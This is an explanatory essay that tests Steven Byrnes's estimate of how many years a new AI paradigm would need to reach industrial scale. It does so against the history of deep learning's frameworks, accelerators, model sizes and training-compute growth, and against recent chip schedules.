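# How quickly a new AI learning paradigm could reach industrial scale: the evidence from deep learning

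## The question and the seven-year argument

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's prominent AI systems. It uses neural networks, which are large, layered webs of simple arithmetic units, and trains them by adjusting the numbers inside to reduce errors. It is one learning paradigm, meaning a family of machine learning methods with its own core algorithm. Some researchers expect another paradigm to replace it. A new paradigm would probably begin as research code that a handful of people could run, whereas deep learning now has polished software, specialised chips, a large trained workforce and training runs that cost many millions of dollars. How many years would the new paradigm need to catch up?

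In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, uses the history of deep learning to estimate how quickly a new paradigm could reach industrial scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, dates from 2012. Byrnes dates TensorFlow, Google's software package for building neural networks, to 2015. He dates PyTorch, a rival package, and the first TPU, a Google chip for neural-network arithmetic, to 2016. By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a text-generating model with more than a billion adjustable numbers. Byrnes puts the time from a surprising research result to something like an industry at "maybe 7 years".

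Byrnes then argued that a successor should need less time. The field already has the people and money, the servers and the tools to run them, and its engineers know how to split a large calculation across many chips. Companies also now accept that one training run may cost millions of dollars and that it can be worth designing a chip solely for machine learning. All of this would remain if the core algorithm changed. He listed PyTorch, TPUs, teaching materials and part of the workforce's training among the things that would still need rebuilding. His median guess was 3 to 6 years. He also warned that he did not know the history of deep learning very well, so his dates deserve checking.

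Deep learning took about seven years to pass through academia, companies and developer communities, which is evidence against the view that these institutions would delay a new paradigm for much longer. Someone who holds that view can argue that academics need time to work out what a radical result means, companies need time to build on it, and developer communities form slowly; a new programming language can take more than ten years to win wide use. If these delays add up, a new paradigm remains far from practical use even after someone has found it.

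### Neural networks, and what AlexNet did

Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network computes its output from a weighted average of the numbers it receives. The weights are parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024) gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

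Training starts from random parameters. The computer feeds in an image of a 2, measures how far the output lies from the right answer, and works out for every parameter how a small increase would change the error. That quantity is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, finds the gradients efficiently by working back from the last layer to the first. The cycle repeats over thousands of examples, or trillions in the largest models.

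This is a great deal of arithmetic, but it splits into small pieces that a computer can do at the same time. An ordinary processor mostly works through its instructions in order. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip for drawing video-game scenes, with hundreds of small calculating units that work side by side. The term "accelerator" covers both GPUs and purpose-built chips such as the TPU. A framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, is the software layer above the chip. A researcher describes the network, and the framework computes the gradients and passes the work to the accelerator.

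Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet in a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her team had assembled. The contest used 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. Support vector machines, an older and mathematically tidier method, had won in 2010 and 2011, but barely improved between the two years. AlexNet cut the error rate from about 25 percent, the 2011 winner's result, to about 15 percent. The team had trained it on two gaming graphics cards. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed.

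AlexNet's design was old. LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in the 1980s, described a similar network in 1998, as Understanding AI recounts. His had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. By 2012 researchers had the labelled images and fast chips that a network of AlexNet's size needed, so the seven years begin when a decades-old idea became practical. Counting from the 1986 backpropagation paper instead gives 33 years to GPT-2. The later start is defensible because 2012 is when the result became hard to ignore, but a new paradigm could also spend a long time producing only modest results.

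### Discovery, scale-up and diffusion

Discussions of how soon a new paradigm could matter tend to conflate three periods. The wait for a discovery lasts from today until someone gets a decisive result. Scale-up time runs from that result to industrial scale, which deep learning has reached. Diffusion is the time a working technology takes to spread among firms, households or scientific fields. Byrnes's seven years measure only scale-up time.

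In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long the next AI breakthrough will take. He is answering people who argue that human-level AI must be far off because large language models (LLMs) can never reach it. LLMs are deep-learning models that learn to predict text and that companies then tune for use. Judging by how long ago the last breakthroughs came, he expects another advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs, in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning itself in sixteen. He gives a 25 percent chance that the first arrives within three years and the same chance that the second arrives within five. He discusses scale-up only briefly, saying that it took up most of the five years between the transformer and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and that the leading laboratories have now done that scaling.

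Alexander's five years and Byrnes's seven measure different things. Alexander counts from the transformer, which was a new design within deep learning, so the people who built on it had frameworks, GPUs and trained colleagues from the start. He also stops at a commercial success, while Byrnes stops at a billion-parameter model, GPT-2. If Alexander had stopped at GPT-2, which was also a transformer, he would have counted two years.

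Diffusion can come before scale-up. In the 1990s banks used LeCun's networks to process cheques, and at one point those networks read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. But researchers could not get neural networks to work well on larger and more complex images, and the field went out of fashion again. In the more familiar order, a method has excellent software and enormous training runs years before most firms change how they work.

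### What counts as industrial scale

Byrnes describes the end of the process as "optimized, tested, well-understood, widely-used, industrial-scale systems", which is hard to date. His list of events does suggest four marks that one can measure:

- Mature frameworks let outsiders build and train a model with documented, maintained software. Release dates and user numbers give a rough date for this.
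- Suitable accelerators are available in volume, to buy or to rent. A prototype in one company's laboratory would not be enough.
- A trained workforce exists beyond the inventors and their students. Papers, course enrolments and job advertisements all give partial counts.
- Training runs are very large. The usual unit is training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single sum or multiplication. Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report on AI timelines Byrnes was answering, put the largest run of 2019 at about 10²³ FLOP. That run produced AlphaStar, a game-playing system.

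Nobody has fixed a threshold for any of these four marks, and a strict judge could consider GPT-2 too small and choose a later end date. A paradigm may also meet the marks at different times. If industrial scale requires all four, a paradigm reaches it only when it meets the last one.

The marks do not measure how capable the resulting systems are. GPT-2 satisfied Byrnes's test of size in 2019 but was much worse than a person at most tasks. A new paradigm could likewise have software, chips, staff and giant training runs and still be good at only a few things.

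Byrnes's 2021 post keeps the two apart in its own sums. It deals with a special case, a learning algorithm like the human brain's, and it treats the training of a human-level model as a separate item on the schedule. Cotra's median figure for the brain's computation is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

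AlphaStar's training used a tenth as much computation and took 14 days. At the same speed, the larger run would take 140 days if the new algorithm could be split across chips as well as AlphaStar's was. Byrnes was unsure that it could. He thought it plausible, by which he meant a probability above about 25 percent, that training time would add less than five years.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes separates industrial scale from human-level AI much further than he had before. He guesses that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would lie between a new paradigm's first impressive results and superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He also guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch. If he is right, human-level AI could arrive before the paradigm had a framework, a workforce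 or a chip of its own, and scale-up time would be of little use for predicting when it arrives. Byrnes acknowledges that very few people working on AI safety share this view. The same post puts human-level AI "probably 5–25 years" away, but that range includes the wait for a discovery, so it does not revise his earlier estimate of 3 to 6 years.

### One case and one adjustment

Forecasting from the past requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. A psychologist who wants to know how long her textbook will take to write could look up how long books take, or textbooks, or psychology textbooks, and she would probably get three different averages. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose work this method is based on, called forecasting from past cases taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of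 the project itself, such as the chapters she has planned and the hours she has free. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who rely on the inside view tend to underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost.

Byrnes's argument uses both an outside view and an inside view. The seven-year figure is an outside view based on a single case, deep learning. The reduction to 3 to 6 years is an inside view, based on a judgement about what engineers could reuse (call this carry-over). Inside views usually produce estimates that are too short, so the reduction needs its own evidence, though it may be right. More accurate dates for deep learning would not provide that evidence.

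Deep learning alone cannot show whether seven years is quick, slow or ordinary, because it is a single case, and one that people chose because it succeeded so spectacularly. Methods that stalled have no scale-up time, so they are left out of the comparison unless someone looks for them. Checking the seven-year figure therefore requires firm dates for each milestone, some measure of how much was already in place before AlexNet, and the historical records of other methods, including those that went nowhere.

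Estimating the carry-over requires knowing which parts of the present industry are specific to deep learning and which would serve any method that needs a lot of arithmetic. It also requires knowing which part took longest to develop. Take an invented case in which frameworks need four years, chips five and a workforce seven, all starting at once. The total is seven years. A successor that inherited finished chips would save no time, because the workforce would still take seven years. If it instead inherited enough skilled people to halve that time, chips would take longest and the total would fall to five years. Byrnes's list of things that would transfer is long and mostly plausible, but the years saved depend on whether it includes the slowest item. A method that ran badly on today's chips might even need more than seven years, with all the money and most of the people already in place.

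## The historical record: software, model size and first products

Byrnes counted from AlexNet in 2012, but by then the training method was more than forty years old, ImageNet had been out for three years, and free software could already compute gradients on a GPU. The later software milestones are harder to date than his list suggests, because frameworks took years to go from a first version to one that outsiders could rely on.

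### Before 2012

Several people worked out backpropagation independently. Jürgen Schmidhuber's overview *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the efficient form of the method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos described it again in 1974 and David Parker in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous. According to the survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves.

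LeCun and his colleagues soon applied the method. In 1989 they published a network that read handwritten postcodes, and cheque readers followed in the 1990s. These systems read small images and chose among few possible answers. A bank needed only one such system and could leave its maintenance to the supplier, which is probably why cheque reading created so little demand for general software.

In 2009, Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia's GPUs, and the quality of the results surprised him. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, but the company refused. By 2012, several groups had reported state-of-the-art speech results with deep networks.

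Li's team was meanwhile building ImageNet. She first planned to hire students to check pictures from Google's image search, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, cut that to two years. The finished collection held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. It attracted little notice. A conference accepted the paper in 2009 only as a poster, and the ImageNet contest drew 11 teams in 2010 and fewer in 2011.

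The components existed, but hardly anyone had combined them at a useful scale. Training was slow, so researchers commonly shrank their data and networks until a run would finish in a practical time. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, described images of 32 by 32 pixels as typical and put other large networks of the time at around 10 million parameters. They suspected that this shrinking was partly why deep networks had learned to detect little beyond edges and blobs. If so, the field was stuck, because small networks produced modest results, which gave nobody a reason to pay for large ones.

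Software was another obstacle. Anyone who invented a new kind of network usually had to derive its gradients by hand, then code and debug them. Léon Bottou and LeCun were among the few who automated the derivation. Their 1988 system, SN, combined a programming language with automatic gradients, and its successor, LUSH, followed in 2002.

### How software finds a gradient

Automatic differentiation removed the pen-and-paper work. Every calculation in a network is a chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation has a known rule for how its output responds to a small change in its input. The software records the operations as they run, then works backward through them, applying each rule and multiplying the results together.

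A two-step example shows how it works. Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*. It predicts *p* = *w* × *x*, and its error is *e* = (*p* − *t*)², where *t* is the right answer. Let *x* = 3, *w* = 2 and *t* = 5.

Forward: *p* = 2 × 3 = 6, and then *e* = (6 − 5)² = 1.

In the backward pass through the second step, the rate of change of *e* with respect to *p* is 2 × (*p* − *t*) = 2.

Backward, through the first step: *p* changes at a rate of *x* = 3 for each unit of change in *w*.

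Gradient of *e* with respect to *w* = 2 × 3 = 6.

Raising *w* by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.06, so training lowers *w*. With a step size of 0.01, *w* falls from 2 to 1.94 and the error drops from 1 to about 0.67.

The obvious alternative to a backward pass is to change each parameter slightly and rerun the whole calculation, which for AlexNet would have meant 60 million extra runs to get one set of gradients. A backward pass produces the whole set at once, typically with two or three times the computation of a single run, as Baydin and colleagues explain. In their test on a formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula once, while changing the variables one at a time took about 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the program has to keep its intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them.

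Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program to do this automatically in 1980. Engineers in fields such as fluid dynamics took up the technique, but *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) reports that machine-learning practitioners were still making "scant use" of the tools in April 2014. The two research communities were mostly unaware of each other. This supports the view that institutions will slow a new paradigm down, since the people who needed the software did not look for it during the decades it was available.

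### From hand-written code to frameworks

The University of Montreal's Theano was the main early exception. Its team had worked on it since 2008, four years before AlexNet. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano* that a user wrote the model as formulas in Python. Theano then derived the gradients, simplified the formulas and generated fast code for an ordinary processor or a GPU, and the user could switch between the two by changing a setting. Engineers using Theano no longer had to derive gradients or write GPU code for standard operations. Torch, whose seventh version dates from 2011, offered ready-made layers that included their gradient code, so its users could assemble a network from parts.

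Krizhevsky still wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet. The hard part was convolution, which slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. He released the code, so other people didn't have to write those routines. A later version, cuda-convnet2, ran well on large batches of images but poorly on batches of 64 or fewer.

Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in 2014. Its users described a network layer by layer in a text file, so a standard image network needed almost no programming. They could also start from the Berkeley team's reference models. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) reported in *Caffe* that the software could process over 40 million images a day on one GPU.

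Each of these packages had its own GPU routines, and someone had to rewrite them whenever the chips changed. Nvidia took over that job in 2014 with cuDNN, a library of tuned routines that any framework could call. The library, described in *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), turned convolution into matrix multiplication, which GPUs already did very efficiently. To avoid storing many copies of the same pixels, it assembled the large matrix piece by piece in the chip's fast memory. Caffe ran 36 percent faster on a standard model with cuDNN. The library ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2, which was still faster in some conditions. The larger gain was in upkeep, because cuDNN also ran well on a newer generation of GPU without users having to retune it.

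Google released TensorFlow in 2015 to replace DistBelief, its in-house system. The company had been maintaining separate software for training large models and for running them in products. Its white paper, *TensorFlow* (2016), describes a single system that runs on anything from a phone to hundreds of machines with thousands of GPUs. Engineers no longer had to rewrite a trained model for deployment or write code to move data between chips. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) point out in *TensorFlow* that DistBelief had also built in one way for machines to share parameters, whereas TensorFlow let developers try new training algorithms.

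Theano and TensorFlow required users to define the whole calculation in a special mini-language before the framework ran it. In Theano, users had to write loops with a special operation called Scan instead of ordinary Python loops. Mistakes were hard to trace because the code that failed was not the code the user had written. Facebook's PyTorch let users write normal Python, including loops and conditions, and recorded the operations as they ran. It followed two smaller projects, autograd and Chainer, that already worked this way.

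PyTorch had its first test version in September 2016, its public release in January 2017 and version 1.0 in October 2018. Google released JAX in December 2018. JAX can produce the gradient of an ordinary numerical function or compile the function for an accelerator, and some people use it for calculations unrelated to deep learning. In 2023, PyTorch 2.0 added a command that compiles a model into code that runs up to twice as fast, which replaced some of the tuning that specialists used to do by hand.

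Training on many chips at once required more tools. Horovod, which Uber released in 2017, combined the gradients from many GPUs so engineers did not have to program the exchange themselves. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft released in 2020, split a model's parameters and the data structures used to train it across GPUs when they were too large for one.

The date at which deep learning had mature frameworks depends on what the user needed. For a standard image classifier, Caffe with cuDNN was enough in 2014. For a researcher who wanted to build something new and train it on many machines, 2015 to 2017 is more reasonable, and OpenAI used TensorFlow for its first GPT model in 2018. Byrnes's 2016 date for PyTorch refers to the test version, and a stricter standard would require version 1.0. The range is therefore 2014 to 2018, two to six years after AlexNet. Counting from the start of work on Theano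 adds another four years, and that work did shorten the development that followed.

### How quickly researchers changed frameworks

Users switched frameworks quickly. In May 2016 Theano had about 250 contributors, more than 3,000 members on its user mailing list and 38,000 downloads in the previous month. Its team stopped developing it in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). In 2018 Facebook merged Caffe2, a successor to Caffe, into PyTorch, according to *Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings on Machine Learning Software* (2024). OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would move to PyTorch, less than four years after PyTorch's first test version.

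At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about 80 percent of the papers that named a framework used PyTorch by 2023. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this figure to the website Papers with Code. It also cites a 2023 poll by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which TensorFlow was still slightly ahead.

Data from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, show what people outside research laboratories use. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) counts the software that users load in the code they share. TensorFlow leads over the site's whole history, but PyTorch has been overtaking it since late 2023. Most researchers who named a framework had already moved to PyTorch when Kaggle's users were just starting to shift, so the date of a field's adoption can differ by years depending on whom one counts.

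These switches between frameworks are weak evidence about a new paradigm, because someone who went from Theano to PyTorch kept the same networks, gradients and GPUs and mainly had to learn new commands. The switches do show that people did not stay with an inferior tool for long just because it already had many users.

### A billion parameters, early

Byrnes's seven-year period ends with GPT-2, but Google had trained a network with a billion parameters before AlexNet won its contest. Le and colleagues described the network in December 2011. They trained it for three days on unlabeled images, one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. One of its neurons learned to respond to faces. That neuron could detect faces with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face".

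The run depended on DistBelief, which divided the work in two ways (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*). It split the network across machines, so the network could be too large for any one of them. It also trained many copies of the network on different portions of the data. Each copy sent its gradients to shared servers and fetched updated parameters without waiting for the others, so its parameters were usually slightly out of date. The Google team had little theoretical basis for thinking this was safe, but found that it worked remarkably well.

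Adding machines sped up some models much more than others. The team's largest image network, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines. A speech network with 42 million parameters trained only 2.2 times as fast on eight machines, and using more than eight slowed it down. Its neurons were so densely connected that the machines spent their time exchanging messages.

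A year later, a group at Stanford, with a colleague from Nvidia, did the same kind of training for far less money. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes how they trained billion-parameter networks in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. With 16 machines, they reached 11.2 billion parameters. The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's equipment had cost about $1 million, while equipment of the kind the Stanford group used cost about $20,000.

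The system still took experts to build. The group's first attempt at a key GPU routine ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. To bring the routine close to the chip's limit, they had to change the neural network, grouping neurons so that the work became dense matrix multiplication. They also needed faster connections between machines. A GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying those parameters to another machine over ordinary network cables would have taken at least eight seconds, so the group bought the fast connections that supercomputers use. They suggested that someone might one day package such routines as a library. Bryan Catanzaro, the colleague from Nvidia, co-wrote the cuDNN paper the following year.

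The 11.2-billion-parameter network also performed worse than the one with 1.8 billion parameters. Its best neuron for faces scored 86.5 percent, compared with 88.2 percent in the smaller network, and its best neuron for cats scored 69.4 percent, compared with 73.0 percent. Coates and his colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a combination of algorithm and design that made good use of the extra size. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reported a network of 15 billion parameters, trained on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It had three layers, and one of its builders' next aims was to add more.

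These were first instances. A capability becomes routine when other competent teams can reproduce it with software they did not write and hardware they can buy or rent, and when the result is worth the cost. By 2013 the hardware was affordable, but the software had not been packaged for others to use. Larger models also did not yet give better results, so teams had little reason to build billion-parameter models regularly.

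Parameter counts also make these early networks look larger than they were. AlexNet's convolutional layers apply the same few parameters to every part of the image, so each parameter is used in many multiplications. The networks at Google and Stanford gave every neuron its own parameters, so they had many parameters but did relatively little arithmetic with each. Training compute is therefore a better measure of size.

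If measured only by when a model reached a billion parameters, scale-up time could be less than zero, about one year or nearly seven years, depending on whether the endpoint is Google's network, the Stanford cluster or GPT-2. GPT-2 is the best endpoint of the three because its size clearly improved its results. But it too came from a single well-funded laboratory, so 2019 is the date of a useful billion-parameter model, and such models became routine somewhat later.

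### The first products

Large companies released deep learning products before frameworks had matured. Google put a deep network into Android's voice search in 2012, three years after the speech result from Hinton's group. In May 2013, about seven months after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, it let people search their own unlabelled photographs for things such as flowers or cars. TensorFlow did not exist yet, but Google had DistBelief and had bought the company formed by AlexNet's creators.

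In 2014, Facebook's researchers described DeepFace, a face-recognition network with close to human accuracy on a standard test. The company was already suggesting names for faces in users' photographs, so the network improved an existing feature and no single launch date marks the change. Coates and Catanzaro went to work on speech at the Chinese search company Baidu, where the team went from no infrastructure to a working speech recogniser in a few months, according to The Next Platform. Both men had already built a GPU cluster for deep learning, and a team without that experience would probably have needed longer.

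The seven months that photo search took are a poor guide to how long a new paradigm would need for its first product, because Google already had the photographs, the users and a working service, and the contest had tested almost the same task. Translation took two years. Sutskever and two colleagues at Google published a method in 2014 in which one network processes a sentence and another produces its translation, and Google launched neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Producing each translation word by word takes a lot of arithmetic, and Google relied on its new TPUs to make the service fast enough.

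## The historical record: from graphics cards to purpose-built chips

AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games and already sold in large numbers. Byrnes's list of milestones omits these cards. Its only piece of hardware is the first TPU, which he dates to 2016, so a reader could wrongly conclude that chips suitable for training arrived four years after AlexNet.

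### Why a graphics card suits a neural network

In a layer of 1,000 neurons that all receive the same 1,000 inputs, each neuron multiplies every input by its own weight. A single example therefore needs a million multiplications, and none of them depends on the result of another. Researchers usually process examples in batches, and a batch of 192 needs 192 million multiplications, all of the same form. The backward pass consists mostly of similar work.

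An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to circuits that keep recent data nearby and manage the order of instructions. GPU designers leave out most of these circuits to fit in more calculating units. This design works well for programs that multiply large tables of numbers but badly for programs that keep branching into special cases.

Early on, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for anything except graphics had to write the calculation as a drawing task, with the numbers supplied as images and the answers returned as coloured pixels. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let programmers write the calculation directly in a version of C, a common programming language. The programmer splits the work into blocks and each block into threads, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. For a neural network, one block might handle one training example, with a thread for each number in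 it.

Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured the benefit by training deep belief networks, a type of layered network popular at the time, on both a gaming card with 240 small cores and the two-core processor in the same computer. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest gains on the largest networks. Training a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples took about 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the processor. The Stanford group could train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day, while other groups' networks of this type had roughly 2 to 4 million.

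They had to reorganise the calculation to get these results. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow. When they multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the arithmetic took 0.5 percent of the time and copying took nearly all the rest. So they kept the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks. The gain also depended on the algorithm. A network made of many small overlapping patches ran only about ten times as fast, because its tables were too small to use the card's full capacity. Sparse coding, a different learning method, ran only 5 to 15 times as fast, even with a new parallel algorithm they designed for it.

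By 2012 a better card was available, the GTX 580 with 3 gigabytes of memory, and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of them in five to six days. He and his colleagues expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve their results without new ideas, and the games industry was already paying for the faster GPUs.

Google had trained its billion-parameter network on 1,000 ordinary machines instead of GPUs. Coates and colleagues called that approach "scaling out" and the use of GPUs "scaling up". Scaling out was expensive for almost everyone, but Google already owned the machines.

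### Google's first TPU

That surplus of machines also explains why Google waited to build a chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but concluded each time that the few suitable applications could run almost for free on spare capacity.

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the computation needed by its speech recognition neural networks would force it to double its data centres. It began a high-priority project to make a chip for inference (running a trained model) and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The target was ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. The team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. Google was using it in its data centres by 2015.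 Byrnes gives the date as 2016, which is when Google announced the chip publicly.

The core of the chip is a 256 by 256 grid of 65,536 multipliers, called a systolic array. Fetching a number from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the grid fetches each number once and uses it many times. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. The inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the running total from the cell above, and sends the new total to the cell below.

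A column with two cells is enough to see it. Let the weights be 2 and 3 and the inputs 4 and 5.

Upper cell: 4 × 2 = 8, which goes down to the cell below.

Lower cell: 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 8 = 23, which leaves the column as the neuron's weighted sum.

Meanwhile, the 4 and the 5 move right into the next column, where the chip multiplies them by another neuron's weights. In the full grid, the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications.

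The chip also works mainly with 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values. That is usually precise enough to run a trained model, and an 8-bit multiplication uses about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Training adjusts parameters by tiny amounts, and almost everyone did it in floating point. The first TPU could therefore take over running models but not training them.

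Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both from the same period, on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of the TPUs' workload. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was about 29 times as fast as the Intel chip and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The TPU server's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times that of the Intel server and 14 to 16 times that of the GPU server.

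These are large gains, but Google reported them for its own chip on its own workload. One of the six networks ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU. Google also required quick answers because people were waiting for them. On one network the limit was 7 milliseconds, which forced the GPU to work in small batches at 37 percent of its top speed. Training has no such limit, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much better a purpose-built training chip would have been. Google left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the memory error protection it required.

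The short schedule also had drawbacks. To avoid delays, the team put the TPU on a card that plugged into existing servers, and left out features that would have saved power when the chip was lightly loaded. At a tenth of full load on one network, it still drew 88 percent of its full power. The team also chose relatively slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the speed of their networks on the TPU. A better system for allocating space in the chip's own memory wasn't ready until 18 months after deployment.

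Other chip designers had noticed neural networks by then, but they concentrated on convolutional networks like AlexNet, which made up only about 5 percent of Google's workload. At the main computer-architecture conference of 2016, nine papers, or 15 percent of the total, described neural-network accelerators, and all nine dealt with convolutional networks. A designer who started from AlexNet's 2012 result could easily have optimised a chip for the wrong kind of network for Google's needs.

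### Chips built for training

Purpose-built hardware for training arrived in 2017. Google announced a second TPU that could train networks as well as run them. In the same month Nvidia announced the V100, a GPU with added units called tensor cores. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers at a time, whereas a tensor core multiplies two four-by-four tables of numbers and adds the result to a third. The V100 was otherwise still a GPU and could run existing CUDA programs.

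Nvidia's route was less risky for its customers. The V100 ran their existing programs, so they could buy it and rewrite the slowest routines later, or wait for Nvidia to update cuDNN. The card also had buyers outside deep learning, including scientists who run large simulations.

### How fast training runs grew

Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated this amount for 123 notable systems, starting in 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. It then doubled about every six months. In late 2015, a separate group of much larger models began to appear, starting with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a human champion at the board game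 Go. Compute for this group doubled roughly every ten months, from a far higher starting point.

Over the seven years that Byrnes counts, the difference between the first two rates is enormous:

Doubling every 21.3 months: 2^(84 ÷ 21.3) ≈ 15 times as much compute.

Doubling every 5.7 months: 2^(84 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 27,000 times as much.

If chips had improved only at their old pace, the remaining factor of about 1,800 would have had to come from using more chips, running them for longer or switching to chips better suited to the work. Most of these options cost money, so the figure partly reflects how much more companies were willing to spend.

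The 27,000-fold figure is very rough. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 4.3 to 9 months for the doubling time, which puts growth over the seven years anywhere from about 650-fold to 760,000-fold. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Sevilla and colleagues think it combined two separate trends, one for ordinary models and one for very large ones. They also admit that they chose the very large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The slower growth among those models could be noise, they add, since their main estimate uses only 16 of them.

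The jump in 2015 matters most for dating industrial scale. The trend for large models begins then, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, three years after AlexNet and more than three years before GPT-2. According to another analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Companies could evidently do very large training runs well before 2019. They did so first for board games, where a program can generate unlimited practice by playing against itself, and language models caught up later.

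### How long hardware takes now

A new paradigm could face four hardware delays: adapting software to existing chips, designing a new chip, manufacturing it in volume, and finding buildings and electricity for it. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with the chip maker Broadcom to run LLMs, provides recent dates for most of these.

OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced that they had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tape-out is the point at which designers send a finished design to the factory. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis count differently. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, start when OpenAI began hiring the team and arrive at about 16 months. Both figures may be right, because the nine months begin with the first code describing the circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Put together, the published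 dates give this sequence:

- Mid-2024: OpenAI starts hiring the design team.
- November 2025: tape-out.
- May 2026: the first chips start running in the laboratory.
- End of 2026: OpenAI expects to have a limited number of working systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported.
- End of 2027: the factory is due to have delivered most of the next year's output, on the schedule that Shan and colleagues describe.

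Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the work began in November 2025, but Shan and colleagues say the tape-out happened that month. Their date is more plausible, because nine months from November would end in August 2026, and Ho himself said that chips were coming online in May.

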